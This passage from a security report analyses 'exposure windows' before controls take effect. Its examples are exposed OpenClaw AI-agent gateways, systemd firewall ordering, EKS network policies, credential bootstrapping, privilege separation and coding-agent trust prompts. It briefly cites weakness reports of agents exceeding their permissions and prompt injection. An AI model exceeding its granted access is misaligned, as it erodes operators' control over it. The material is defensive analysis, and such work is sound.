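Some of these choices come from installation guides. E2B's *OpenClaw gateway* tells users to set the gateway to listen on all addresses because the company's hosting service needs it. The guide turns on token authentication but passes the token in the web address, and it requires separate approval for the browser only in what it calls "secure mode". A Docker guide from Remote OpenClaw lists 0.0.0.0 as the default address and shows authentication for the web interface switched off. The guide from Datawhale,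 a Chinese learning community, keeps the gateway local and notes that the gateway will not start with wider access unless the user configures authentication. A beginner's settings could therefore depend on which guide they find first.

SecurityScorecard found many of the exposed gateways at a small number of hosting companies and suspects that people were reusing insecure deployment templates. The concentration could also arise because rented servers are likely to have public addresses. At least 30% of the installations Censys found were at Alibaba Cloud, though Censys warned that which parts of the internet it can see probably influenced the figure.

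None of these counts shows why each gateway was reachable. *ASTELD* lists Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and deliberate choice as causes, without giving their shares. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies weaknesses reported in OpenClaw and assigns the largest share, 35.3%, to access problems. That category combines permissive defaults with exposed gateways, weak authentication and agents that exceed their permissions, so defaults account for less than 35.3%, possibly much less.

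Other newly deployed agents have similar problems. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites assessments by OWASP, a software security organisation, which often found management ports exposed and programs running with more permissions than they needed. OpenClaw is the best-measured example, but its rapid spread in January may make its figures unrepresentative of less popular agents.

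### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw tightened some default settings before it became famous. *clawdbot 2026.1.8* describes a version that locked down incoming direct messages by default, and the project advised owners to pair with people before letting them talk to the agent. This addressed a separate risk from an exposed control panel. Even if nobody could reach the gateway over the network, the agent might still have taken instructions from a stranger on a chat service.

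The largest change to authentication came in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January. OpenClaw removed the option of running the gateway without authentication, including the "off" choice in setup, and made the default fail closed. It also stopped treating some connections that arrived through the local address as local, which fixed part of the proxy problem. The same release made remote installation easier by adding guides for five cloud services, including DigitalOcean and Oracle.

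According to OpenClaw, a later test version from the end of March, 2026.3.31-beta.1, blocked plugin installations when a security scan failed or found critically dangerous code. It also required the configured token for some local connections that had previously needed none. The current gateway rejects requests from a proxy on the same machine unless the owner has listed that proxy as trusted. It also refuses to start if the token is blank, is the word "undefined" or "null", or is an example copied from the documentation. The project's security check only warns about tokens under 24 characters.

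Not every change made the defaults stricter. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* describes a gateway that still listens only locally on an ordinary machine, but listens on all addresses when it detects that it is running in a container and the owner has set no address. Another version of the documentation, apparently older, gives loopback as the default inside containers too, with instructions for Docker users to change it. Listening on all addresses in a container may therefore have changed from a deliberate setting to the default. In May 2026 OpenClaw extended container detection to machines at the hosting company Fly. Non-local access still requires authentication.

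The option to run without authentication has also returned, but only for trusted local use. The setup process does not offer it, so an owner has to find and choose it. This is close to the loosening guide that CISA and its partners had in mind.

A new default protects only people who install or update to a version that includes it. Of the 23,505 active panels in SecurityScorecard's data, 18,328, or 78%, still carried the name Clawdbot or Moltbot, and the company concludes that most were running versions from before the January fixes. SecurityScorecard published this less than two weeks after the release, so the figure does not show how many owners never updated. Cruz also saw the number of Moltbot installations keep rising after the next name change, which suggests some people were still installing the superseded version.

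### Convenience and caution

The case for permissive defaults is that people give up on software that does not work the first time. A container that accepts connections only from within itself looks broken to a newcomer, and fixing it requires some knowledge of networking. OpenClaw chose to accept connections from outside the container in its Docker script so that the control panel would open in the owner's browser. A maker may also reason that a protection is of little use if users immediately disable it, and that a moderately open default is better than driving people to something less safe.

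Cruz's account gives this argument some support. Owners who ran into the restriction on unencrypted connections looked for ways around it, and a reverse proxy could leave the gateway more exposed than the setting they had first tried to use. But Cruz does not count the owners who circumvented the restriction or those who gave up, so the evidence shows that strict defaults cause frustration without showing how many installations they prevented.

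The usual reply is that few people tighten a setting once the program works. SecurityScorecard reports that a significant portion of the OpenClaw gateways used default configurations, but gives no percentage. In the company's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who leads its threat research, says that when researchers scan for an ordinary vulnerability, the number of exposed machines usually falls after the first count, but the number of exposed OpenClaw gateways kept rising. Turner attributes the rise to new users, so the total could have grown even if many existing owners were closing their gateways.

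Kondracki and colleagues collected better evidence by following new websites for a week. Nearly all the owners with remote login open left it open, though many of them need that service. About half of those with an open MongoDB or SQL Server database also left it open. The scans did not show whether a default setting or the owner had opened a port, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often people keep defaults.

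The rates can still show how much loosening a strict default could tolerate. Suppose a fraction p of owners tighten a permissive default within a week, while a fraction q of owners loosen a strict one. At the end of the week, the permissive default leaves a share of 1 − p exposed and the strict default a share of q. The strict default leaves fewer exposed as long as

p + q < 1

With p at 0.55, as for MongoDB, more than 45% of owners would have to loosen the strict default before it did worse than the permissive one. With p at 0.05, the threshold is 95%. The comparison somewhat favors the permissive default because it ignores the start of the week, when that default exposes every owner, including those who will tighten it later. It also treats all exposures as equally bad, which favors the strict default if owners who struggle with a strict setting choose a more dangerous workaround.

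A maker can sometimes avoid the choice by making the safe route work. Owners had weakened their gateways because of a browser error, which occurred when the control panel could not create a device identity over an unencrypted connection. OpenClaw has since rewritten that part so that a browser can identify itself over any connection and follow the normal approval process. The project has also disabled an older setting that switched the identity check off. It still recommends encryption, because somebody on the network could otherwise read the token, but owners no longer have to turn off a protection to open the panel.

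OpenClaw's authentication also suggests that people keep a strict default when it does not get in their way. Tens of thousands of owners made their gateways reachable from the internet, by choice or by following a guide, but most of the gateways Censys saw still required a token. Many of those owners had changed the default for where the program listened for connections while keeping the default authentication.

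## Which starts first, the program or the restriction on it?

OpenClaw's token check is part of the gateway, so the two start together. A firewall is a separate program, so something has to make sure it is ready before whatever it restricts. Engineers have dealt with this problem for years in systemd, which starts services on a single Linux machine, and Kubernetes, which starts programs across many machines. None of the cases below involves an AI agent.

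### A firewall before the network

When a machine boots, systemd starts services at the same time unless somebody has declared an order between them. Until 2014, there was no way that worked across Linux distributions to start a firewall before the configuration of network interfaces began (Bird, 2014, *Add a network-pre.target to avoid firewall leaks*). The closest marker in the boot sequence, network.target, came too late, so packets could enter or leave the machine before the firewall had loaded its rules.

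Within about two weeks, the systemd developers added a marker, network-pre.target. The marker runs nothing itself. A firewall is set to start before it, and the programs that manage the network are set to start after it. The marker first appeared in version 214, according to *systemd.special(7)*, the manual page for such markers.

Bird explained on the project's mailing list why the firewall had to be in place before the network interfaces came up, not just before the programs that use them started. The Linux kernel forwards traffic between networks, so delaying programs would not stop a machine from forwarding it. While the interfaces are down, it does not matter what software is listening. The marker does not help if somebody brings up an interface in early boot, before systemd takes over. Owners who do this have to take the interface down again themselves.

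### Order without a requirement

Bird wanted the machine to stay off the network until the firewall had started successfully. The original proposal therefore gave network software two settings, After= to make it wait for the firewall and Requires= to make it depend on its starting successfully. The developers kept only After=, and systemd's *Network Configuration Synchronization Points* advises network software to use it without Requires= so that a machine without a firewall doesn't wait for one.

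The two settings are independent, as *systemd.unit(5)*, the manual page on service settings, explains. With Requires= but no After=, systemd starts both services at once. With After= but no Requires=, the network waits until the firewall has finished starting, but systemd considers a service finished once its start-up commands have either succeeded or failed. A typing mistake in the firewall's rules can then have the following result:

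1. systemd runs the command that loads the rules.
2. The command stops with an error.
3. systemd marks the firewall as failed and its start-up as complete.
4. The network software, which was waiting only for completion, brings up the interfaces.

The machine is now online without its firewall, even though everything happened in the right order. Starting the firewall earlier would not have helped. In this report's terms, the control is absent until somebody repairs it.

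The table shows what the network service does under each combination of settings, if its settings name the firewall directly.

| Setting on the network service | Firewall fails to start | systemd skips the firewall because a condition is not met | Firewall stops unexpectedly later |
|---|---|---|---|
| After= | Starts anyway | Starts anyway | Keeps running |
| After= and Wants= | Starts anyway | Starts anyway | Keeps running |
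| After= and Requires= | Does not start | Starts anyway | Keeps running |
| After= and BindsTo= | Does not start | Does not start | Stops |

The first two rows fail open. The third row fails closed only when the firewall reports a failure, and the last row fails closed in all three situations. The middle column matters because a service can be set to start only under certain conditions, such as when a particular file exists. If the file is missing, systemd skips the service almost silently and does not mark it as failed, so Requires= does not stop the network from starting.

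Cerfon (2025), in *target dependency ordering*, asked whether an administrator could easily keep the network down when a typo broke the firewall. Cerfon considered making network-pre.target require the firewall, but expected this to fail because the network programs do not require network-pre.target. The alternative was to make every program that can bring up the network require the firewall, which means keeping a list of those programs up to date.

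The usual configuration sets only the order in which the firewall and the network start. CentOS, a Linux distribution, starts the nftables firewall with a file that places it before a marker called network-pre.target and asks systemd to include that marker in the boot. Nothing in the file stops the network from starting if the rules fail to load. cPanel's */etc/sysconfig/nftables.conf no longer loading at startup*, a support thread from a maker of web-hosting software, describes an operator who found, after a system upgrade and a reboot, that nftables had failed to start and almost no rules were in force. The rules file still had the right contents, and the same setup had worked for four months.

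There are reasons to accept this risk. The systemd manual often recommends Wants= over Requires= because the system then copes better when a service fails. If a typing mistake keeps a rented server's network down, the server is also hard to repair, because the owner normally logs in over that network. But a missing firewall is easy to overlook, because a program that does not directly depend on it reports no error. *please introduce more special targets for facilities like entropy, or netfilter rules*, a request to the systemd developers, notes that some facilities are very important for security although other services do not directly depend on them.

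noah (2025), in *Systemd dependency cycle with several packages*, quotes a Debian user whose system failed closed. After a reboot, several services were missing, including the virus scanner. The software that relied on the scanner refused to work without it, so no uploaded file went unscanned. People lost a service for a while, but the user had no unscanned files to track down afterwards.

The user's log showed a problem with the declared order. Several services were set to start after one another in a circle, so none could start first, and systemd broke the circle by cancelling the start of one of them. Pilcher (2026), in *Ordering cycle caused by systemd-networkd-resolve-hook.socket*, reports another circle on Fedora 44, where the nftables firewall had to wait for the basic system, which had to wait for a component that started only after the firewall. In both cases, systemd cancelled something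 other than the firewall. Still, a correct-looking configuration file does not prove that every service in it started, so an administrator has to check the log.

Some firewalls also cannot start as early as users might like. For example, firewalld needs D-Bus, a service that programs use to exchange messages. In *making firewalld an early boot service*, a 2022 discussion among systemd users and developers, one participant warned that placing network-pre.target ahead of D-Bus would make each wait for the other.

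### What Kubernetes guarantees

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. A network policy sets out which connections a pod may open or accept. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod without a policy can connect to anything and accept any connection. Once a policy covers a pod's incoming or outgoing connections, only those it permits are possible in that direction. An administrator can also write a policy that covers every pod in a namespace, a named group of pods, and permits no connections.

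Kubernetes stores these policies, but a separate network plugin has to enforce them. If the plugin does not support policies, creating one has no effect. With a plugin that follows the documentation, a new policy takes effect in stages:

1. The administrator creates the policy.
2. The plugin takes some time to process it. A pod created during this time "may be started unprotected", and the plugin restricts it later.
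3. The plugin finishes. From then on, it isolates every new pod that the policy covers before the pod starts, so the restriction applies from the first instant of the first container.
4. The plugin opens the connections that the policy permits, either immediately or a little later. In the worst case, a new pod briefly has no network at all.

Creating the policy before the pod is the right order, but the policy takes effect only at t_control, when the plugin finishes applying it, and Kubernetes' interface does not report that moment. The administrator can wait and hope the wait was long enough, or start a harmless pod and try a connection that the policy forbids. A blocked connection on one machine does not show that the policy is in force on the others, because the plugin may apply it at slightly different times on each.

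This window opens once for each new policy. If an administrator creates a policy that blocks everything and the plugin processes it before the first real pod exists, later pods covered by that policy should have no window.

### Two ways to start a pod on Amazon EKS

On EKS, Amazon's hosted version of Kubernetes, the administrator chooses between two modes. In standard mode, a new pod starts with all traffic allowed while the network plugin configures its policies. In strict mode, it starts with all traffic denied (AWS, *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies*). Standard mode is the default, according to the plugin's documentation (AWS, *amazon-vpc-cni-k8s*, 2025).

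kervrosales (2024), in *Network Policy Not Enforced on Initial Creation*, began a discussion in which achevuru, replying for the AWS project, compared the two. The timelines run from left to right:

| Mode | Before the program starts | Program starts | Usually the next 1–3 seconds | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pod receives a network address | All traffic allowed | All traffic still allowed | Policy applies |
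| Strict, first pod of a group | Plugin blocks all traffic | All traffic denied | All traffic still denied | Policy applies |
| Strict, later copies of that pod | Plugin applies the policy already in use | Policy applies | Policy applies | Policy applies |

The delay comes from how the plugin applies policies. AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting Kubernetes network policies* explains that an administrator writes a policy in terms of labels, such as "pods labelled nginx", and a controller translates the labels into network addresses. A program on each machine then loads the resulting rules into the Linux kernel. A new pod has no address until Kubernetes creates it, so in standard mode the work for that pod cannot begin before then. A rule that blocks everything needs no addresses, which helps explain how strict mode can apply one before the pod's program starts.

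Standard mode therefore creates an exposure window for every pod, however long ago the administrator created the policy. Another participant in the discussion, samox73, pointed out that this departs from the Kubernetes documentation, which requires pods to be isolated from the moment they start once the plugin has processed the policy. Strict mode meets that requirement, but it also blocks pods that no policy covers, which departs from normal Kubernetes behaviour. samox73 wanted something closer to the documentation, with pods that have a policy starting closed and all others starting open.

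A delay in enforcing the policy may not explain the failure that kervrosales originally reported. The policy was in place before the application, but visitors could still reach the application until kervrosales deleted and recreated the policy. Restarting the pods did not help. A delay of a few seconds should have ended on its own, so the policy had probably failed to take effect at all.

### Connections opened during the gap

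wiseelf (2023), in *Network policy blocks established connections to STS*, published logs from an EKS pod that show the gap in detail. The pod ran a scheduled job that first had to contact STS, Amazon's service for temporary credentials.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00.7 | The pod receives its network address |
| 14:00:02 | The program starts |
| 14:00:03.5 | AWS's enforcement program finds the pod |
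| 14:00:03.7 | The enforcement program attaches filters for incoming and outgoing traffic |
| 14:00:03.8 | The filter drops a reply from STS |

The log records the program's start time only to the nearest second, so the window lasted between 0.7 and 1.7 seconds. During that time, the program opened a connection to STS. The policy blocked only incoming connections, so it permitted this outgoing one. But the enforcement program had missed the start of the connection, so it treated the reply as new incoming traffic. The job was still stuck about 22 hours later, although new connections from the same pod worked.

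The policy took effect late and broke wiseelf's job, which it was supposed to allow. In Kubernetes, whether a new policy affects connections that are already open depends on the plugin. In 2024 achevuru presented the cut-off as a safeguard, because any connection opened before the policy took effect would end once it did. By July 2025 the plugin behaved differently. According to AWS, standard mode always lets in the reply to a packet that a pod sent while all traffic was allowed, and checks the pod's next outgoing packet against the policy. A job like wiseelf's should now continue, while a forbidden connection should end at its next outgoing packet.

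Neither version recovers data that has already left. In kervrosales's discussion, jan-g gave the example of a program that collects the machine's cloud credentials from Amazon's metadata service and sends them to an attacker before the policy applies. If each exchange with a distant server takes 50 milliseconds, a program can complete 20 in one second, and sending a key needs only a few. The malicious Axios library acted within two seconds, so a window of one to three seconds can be long enough for real malware.

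AWS offers a setting, ANNOTATE_POD_IP, that can shorten the delay. With it, the plugin writes the new address into the pod's record itself, so the enforcement program need not wait for a slower component to report it. In achevuru's estimate, this brings the delay below one second. The setting seemed to solve the problem for one participant, while another gained perhaps a second. The plugin also needs permission to modify pods' records, and AWS advises administrators to assess that risk before granting it.

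Some operators delayed the program instead. wiseelf added a five-second pause before the main script and had no further trouble. The pause moves t_start, while ANNOTATE_POD_IP moves t_control. Five seconds is a guess, and a busy cluster could take longer. An operator on GitHub tried to avoid guessing by using an init container, which must finish before the main program starts. The init container searched the enforcement program's log for a message that the filters were attached, but the operator found that even this did not work reliably.

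### The cost of starting closed

Strict mode closes the window but requires the administrator to know in advance what every program needs. Name lookup is usually the first thing to permit, because a program that cannot look up a server's address will fail even if the policy lets it connect to that server. CoreDNS, the service that answers these lookups, runs in its own pods, which need a policy too. AWS re:Post's troubleshooting guide notes that strict mode automatically permits health checks from the pod's own machine. The administrator has to permit everything else, and the guide recommends trying this on a test system first. Strict mode's initial block does not apply to pods that use the machine's own network address.

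Operators objected to the amount of work. samox73 expected that writing policies for a large cluster could take several days. Another user, creinheimer, ruled out strict mode because of the work and the risks, even though standard mode was causing random failures. The operator on GitHub had tried strict mode and abandoned it after seeing a 25% failure rate. That figure comes from one installation with one version of the plugin, so it is weak evidence of how strict mode performs elsewhere.

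achevuru replied to samox73 by proposing one policy per namespace that allows all traffic, for pods without a more specific policy. This is quick to set up but easy to get wrong. Kubernetes combines policies by adding up what they permit, so once a pod has a policy that allows all traffic, no other policy can restrict it. A policy that covers the whole namespace is therefore suitable only if no pod there needs restricting. Otherwise, the administrator has to limit it to the pods that don't. achevuru also said that AWS was considering a way to exempt whole namespaces from strict mode.

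Programs that try to connect only once caused another difficulty. In jan-g's cluster, one such program, which adjusts the number of machines, started without network access, could not determine its Amazon region, and stopped with an error. Kubernetes suggests using an init container that waits until the necessary destinations are reachable. The systemd developers expect well-written software to retry when it cannot reach a server, which would put part of the responsibility on the program.

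An init container of this kind works well in strict mode, where reaching a destination shows that the plugin has applied the permissions. In standard mode, the same test succeeds immediately because everything is reachable, so it doesn't show that the restrictions are in place. The init container would instead have to keep trying a forbidden connection until it failed.

Strict mode also had a fault. According to AWS re:Post's *AWS VPC CNI*, a pod started with all traffic denied and then followed its policies as intended, but it allowed all traffic if an administrator deleted those policies. AWS fixed this in version 1.19.3 of the plugin, so that the pod went back to denying all traffic. The control was inadequate rather than late, because there was no exposure window at start-up. The fault also made kervrosales's remedy dangerous in strict mode, because deleting and recreating a policy would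 have left the pod open in between.

### Restrictions set by the launcher

In strict mode, Kubernetes does not finish creating the pod until the plugin has put a filter in place, so the program never runs without one. In standard mode, Kubernetes launches the program and separate software restricts it afterwards, so the program carries out its first instructions unrestricted. Faster software can shorten this gap but cannot eliminate it. Other programs start with broad privileges and then restrict themselves, which also leaves a gap before the restriction takes effect.

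The two designs also behave differently when the enforcement software is missing. AWS warns that pod creation can fail if an administrator removes the software but leaves strict mode on. If software that applies restrictions after launch crashes, programs can still start, and new ones run unrestricted until somebody notices. The systemd firewall is an intermediate case. It normally starts before the network, but the network can start without it unless the administrator has added a requirement. An administrator can find out how a system behaves by disabling the control on a test machine and trying to start the program.

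In strict mode, the first pod of a group still waits one to three seconds for its permissions. But, as with fail-safe defaults in general, an owner is more likely to notice a late permission than a late restriction. Starting with access blocked is therefore safer for unchecked code, such as a newly downloaded package. For a well-tested program that holds no secrets, an operator might reasonably prefer a second of exposure to several days of writing policies.

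## Why can some controls not be in place before the first start?

Starting closed assumes that everything the control depends on already exists. Sometimes a system can obtain it only by running. Suppose a company keeps its passwords and keys in a central store, which releases them only to machines it recognises. A new server then runs into a circle:

1. The server asks the store for a database password.
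2. The store requires proof of which machine is asking.
3. The server needs a credential to give that proof, and its credentials are in the store.

The strongest objection to containing a system before it starts is that the server needs a credential to open its credential store, and that first credential can't come from the store itself. A second store would not help, because the server would need a credential for that one too. *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)* (Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues), an internet standard for adding new devices to a network, calls it "an impossibility" to establish keys securely without external help.

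On a rented cloud server, the provider usually helps supply the first credentials. Amazon, for example, can identify the machine because it launched it, so its metadata service can provide them. But other programs on the machine may be able to request them too, as in jan-g's example of a program that sends them to an attacker.

Clocks cause a similar problem. A device needs the time to check whether a certificate has expired, but it cannot verify a time server's answer until it has working certificates. Pritikin and colleagues let a device without a reliable clock ignore the dates. The device puts a random number in its request and checks that the reply contains the same number, to confirm that the reply is fresh. In the related standard *Secure Zero Touch Provisioning (SZTP)*, Watsen, Farrer and Abrahamsson (2019) prefer that the manufacturer set the clock. If that is impossible, they recommend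 that the device treat certificates as if they never expire and cannot be revoked, so it would keep accepting a stolen one.

### Trust on first use

SSH, the usual tool for logging in to a remote server, has this problem at the first login. The user's program can tell the server from an impostor only if it already knows the public part of the server's host key. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes a compromise called trust on first use. The program accepts the key unchecked the first time, saves it, and checks the server's key against the saved one at every later connection.

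SSH encrypts the first connection, so someone who only eavesdrops on it learns little. But an attacker who can intercept the traffic can present a false server key, open a second connection to the real server, and read or change everything that passes between the user and the server. If the user logs in with a password, the attacker gets that too. Logging in with a key pair is safer because the proof works for only one connection, but the attacker still sees whatever the user types. An owner following the Oracle guide makes such a first connection just after creating the server, and may soon type in the API key for a paid AI service.

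The unprotected contact may last only seconds, but a false key accepted during it stays saved. To remain unnoticed, the attacker has to intercept every later connection, because the real server's key will not match the saved one. When the keys do not match, the user must delete the saved key before connecting again, according to Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection*. A user who rebuilds servers often may delete the key out of habit and miss a real attack.

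Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of intercepting any one connection, independently of the others. Over 1,000 connections to the same server, the chance of at least one interception is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the program saves the first key and the user heeds its warnings, only an interception of the first connection can go unnoticed, so the risk falls to 0.1%. But a company that creates 1,000 servers and logs in to each once makes 1,000 first connections, so its risk is again about 63%. Trust on first use therefore works much better for a machine kept for years than for one created for a single task.

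In *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), Stajano and Anderson applied the same idea to small wireless devices. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees that makes a sound. Similarly, their device treats the first sender of a secret key as its owner and obeys that owner until it is reset. In one example, a doctor takes a thermometer from a bowl of ten, and the doctor's handheld computer cannot identify by radio which thermometer has answered. Stajano and Anderson therefore recommend touching the two devices together and sending the key through an electrical contact. The key needs no encryption because there is no doubt about which devices are involved.

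This prevents attacks over the radio channel but leaves the device open to anyone who touches it before the owner does. The window closes when the device receives its key and opens again at every reset. A thermometer can reset whenever somebody returns it to the bowl, but a device worth stealing should reset only on its owner's command, so it also needs some protection against tampering. Stajano and Anderson suggest that someone such as the manufacturer could hold a master password that forces a reset if the owner loses the key. The owner then has to trust whoever holds that password, as well as the people who handled the device earlier.

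### An identity from the factory

Network operators often send equipment to shops and branch offices where nobody knows how to configure it. Under Secure Zero Touch Provisioning (SZTP), the manufacturer installs a private key and a certificate that identify the device. It also installs certificates that the device uses to check setup servers and ownership vouchers, which are signed statements of who owns a device. Somebody on site only has to connect the cables. The device then tries its possible sources of setup data in order, such as a USB stick, the local network or a server run by the manufacturer. If none provides data it can trust, it starts again from the first source.

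Like an SSH program at first login, the device may connect to a server it cannot verify. It then applies stricter rules to what it receives:

| Setup data | From a server the device can verify | From any other source |
|---|---|---|
| Address of another server, unsigned | Accepts | Accepts, but does not trust the next server |
| Configuration, unsigned | Accepts | Refuses |
| Configuration signed by the owner | Accepts | Accepts |

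An impostor can therefore send the device to the wrong server but cannot configure the device. The impostor also learns the device's serial number, and perhaps its manufacturer and model, which could help the impostor plan an attack. Watsen and colleagues recommend that devices send an unverified server as little data as possible, and never a password.

BRSKI also restricts what the new device can reach. In most cases the device has no connection except to a proxy, which links it to the registrar, the server that admits devices to the owner's network. Enrolment can take minutes:

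1. The device shows the registrar its factory certificate and provisionally accepts the registrar's own.
2. The registrar decides whether it wants the device and asks the manufacturer's signing service for a voucher.
3. The registrar checks the voucher, and the service's log of earlier claims to the device, before passing the voucher on.
4. The device verifies the voucher with a key from the factory. It now trusts the registrar and can obtain a certificate for the network.

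This answers the objection well because the network restriction takes effect before the device receives its new credential, and allows only the exchange that supplies the credential.

Some exposure remains because the device identifies itself in step 1 but cannot verify the registrar until step 4. Pritikin and colleagues would like a method that hides everyone's identity until all parties agree. But the registrar has to know which manufacturer to ask, and they suspect it may be impossible to find the signing service without identifying the device or the service.

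Both standards make the owner more dependent on the manufacturer. Watsen and colleagues point out that an owner can block the manufacturer's setup servers with a firewall, but cannot stop the signing authorities from issuing a voucher for the device to someone else. With BRSKI, the manufacturer learns the registrar's internet address and when each device joins a network. It could refuse a voucher to a second-hand buyer, or go out of business and leave nobody to issue one. At the lowest security level, the signing service records each claim and gives a voucher to anyone who claims a device. This is close to trust on first use, although the log lets a later owner see who claimed the device before.

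The manufacturer's keys also have to stay safe for as long as anyone might install the device, which can be decades for a spare in a warehouse. A thief with the voucher-signing key could issue false vouchers. To take over a device already in use, the thief would also have to reset it. Pritikin and colleagues give the example of someone doing this by pushing a long paperclip through the ventilation holes of a locked cage. Devices still in their boxes need no reset and remain vulnerable until somebody updates them.

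Watsen and colleagues wrote mainly about physical devices and left virtual machines to future work. For an agent in a container, the software that launches the container can supply an identity before the agent starts, as the factory does for a physical device. The operator must then trust that software and anyone who can change it.

### Giving up privileges after the start

Some programs need more access while starting than they do later. An SSH server, for example, opens a network port that Unix systems traditionally reserve for the superuser, the account with full control of the machine. OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, once kept superuser rights in the process that handled each visitor's messages. A mistake in that code could give a stranger the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between two processes:

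1. The server starts with full rights and waits for a connection.
2. For each connection, it creates a monitor, which keeps those rights and creates a second process, the child.
3. The child confines itself to an empty directory, switches to an otherwise unused account and loses its special rights.
4. The child begins to read what the visitor sends.
5. When the child needs a privileged operation, such as checking a password, it asks the monitor. The monitor permits only the requests that are valid at that stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other.

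Because step 3 comes before step 4, the visitor never communicates directly with a process that has full rights. There is a privileged start, but the window for outsiders is zero by the report's formula. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with only the user's rights.

The monitor stays privileged for as long as the connection lasts, so users have to trust its code and the operating system. Of the 25,980 lines that Provos and colleagues counted, including outside libraries, 32% still ran with privileges. Several serious flaws already found in OpenSSH and its libraries were in the other 68%, where they would no longer have given an attacker control of the machine. Separation slowed a compressed login only slightly, from 0.775 seconds to 0.777. OpenSSH has since made separation mandatory. Separation does not replace a firewall, however, because a compromised child process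 can still open network connections.

OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has a simpler method: according to its *pledge(2)*, a program can declare which groups of operations it will need from then on, such as reading files or using the network. Most operations outside those groups will then cause the system to kill the program, and it cannot recover an ability it has given up. RubyDoc.info's *pledge* describes the mechanism as designed for programs that need many operations during initialisation and fewer once they accept user input. Capsicum, a related mechanism in FreeBSD, lets a program open the files and connections it needs and then enter a mode it cannot leave, in which it can no longer open arbitrary files by name.

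Until the program makes its pledge declaration, a flaw in its start-up code or libraries can cause any damage the user's account permits. This period is usually brief, and a carefully written program reads no untrusted input during it. But the programmer has to make the declaration early enough. A malicious program can omit it, so pledge protects against mistakes in trusted software but not against an unknown package.

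When one program launches another, the new one normally starts without restrictions and, in the manual's words, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". The launching program can avoid this gap by setting limits in advance that apply from the new program's first instruction.

### Circle or convenience?

A circular dependency is real only if nobody else could supply the missing item before the start. For SSH, somebody usually can. Ylonen and Lonvick suggest reading out a short fingerprint of the server's key over the telephone, or having a central authority certify the keys so that users need only the authority's key. They allowed unchecked first connections because no such authority was widely available and because they thought people would otherwise keep using older, unencrypted tools. Even so, they advised against allowing such connections by default. For a company that runs its own servers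 today, an unchecked first login is mostly a convenience.

Many programs could also avoid starting with extra privileges. In OpenSSH, the monitor process opens a terminal that its child process is not allowed to open, then passes the open terminal to the child. A launcher can do the same with a network port or a configuration file, so that the program never needs the extra rights. But the program has to be adapted first, which takes work. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added roughly 3,000. The developers can manage that much work, but someone who has only installed the software seldom can.

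The first credential is different because a new machine cannot give itself an identity that others have reason to believe, so somebody outside has to act first. This does not justify leaving the machine open to everyone in the meantime. The server at the start of this section needs a connection to the credential store, but an operator can block all other connections until the server has its password. The server also does not need every secret at once. Similarly, an operator can remove unneeded secrets before a coding agent starts.

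### Learning what a program needs

An operator may also start a program without restrictions because nobody knows which ones it can run under. Several operators on Amazon EKS rejected strict mode partly for this reason. According to the OpenBSD manual for *pledge*, using the mechanism requires at least some study of the operations a program calls. A developer can find these operations in the source code, but an operator running somebody else's software often has to watch it run to learn them.

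Two Linux security systems, AppArmor and SELinux, let an operator refine rules by observing what a program does. The operator loads a draft set of rules in AppArmor's "complain" mode or SELinux's "permissive" mode, then puts the program through its usual work. The system permits actions that the rules would forbid, but records them. The operator then adds rules to allow the legitimate actions and turns on enforcement.

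Until the operator turns on enforcement, the rules restrict very little, and if that never happens, the control is absent. The exposure window lasts as long as the observation, which may be days, compared with one to three seconds for a pod on EKS in standard mode. The record also shows what the program did, which is not always what it should do. If someone had observed the malicious Axios library this way, the attacker's server would have appeared in the log among the legitimate destinations, and a hurried operator might have approved it.

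Observation seldom has to involve anything valuable, however:

- **Data.** A program that converts documents performs much the same operations on invented documents as on real ones. Invented data may miss unusual cases, but so may a week of real data.
- **Credentials.** The program often needs a credential that works, since it may stop at a failed login and never reach its later steps. A test account with nothing valuable in it is usually enough.
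- **Network.** The program needs plausible replies, which can often come from imitation services on a closed network. An outside service with no test version is harder to replace, but the operator can permit that one destination and block the rest.

An operator can also find out which permissions a program needs by blocking everything and allowing each legitimate need as it appears. This is safer than a permissive run but slower. If a program needs 20 permissions one after another and stops at each refusal, it fails 20 times before it succeeds, whereas a permissive run could reveal all 20 at once. By default, OpenBSD's pledge kills a program at its first violation and, if possible, saves a copy of its memory for the developer to examine. With another setting, the system returns an error instead, so a program that can handle the error may continue and reveal further needs.

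Some access needs appear only in real use, such as those of a job that runs once a year. The operator can therefore block access to the most sensitive files and only record all other access. AppArmor supports this because it enforces explicit deny rules even in complain mode.

An AI agent is harder to profile than an ordinary program because it chooses its actions to suit the task, so permissions learned from one task may not fit the next. Developers testing a new model to learn what it can do have a related problem, but they too can often start with invented data and a closed network.

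## What can run before the user has agreed to trust a project?

A carefully written program restricts what it can do before it reads any untrusted input, as OpenSSH's child process does. This rule is harder to follow in coding agents because some of their settings are stored in the project folder they are about to work on. Storing settings there helps teams because everyone who downloads the project gets the same ones, but it also means that a developer who downloads a stranger's project gets the stranger's settings.

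Many coding agents show a trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a safe order, in which the prompt appears before the company's agent, Bob, starts. If the user declines, Bob runs in a restricted mode that disables or ignores certain features.

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, does several other jobs at start-up. It reads settings from the user's account and from the project. It runs Git, the tool that keeps a project's history, to learn about the code. It starts tool servers, separate programs that give the agent extra abilities through the Model Context Protocol, and it contacts Anthropic's servers, where the language model runs. A project's files can influence each of these jobs, and the trust prompt protects only against what happens after the user has answered it. In the window formula, t_start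 is the moment when something from the project can first take effect, and t_control is the moment when the user's answer takes effect. If the project's code is already running, any time the user spends reading the prompt lengthens the window.

### Three errors of order in Claude Code

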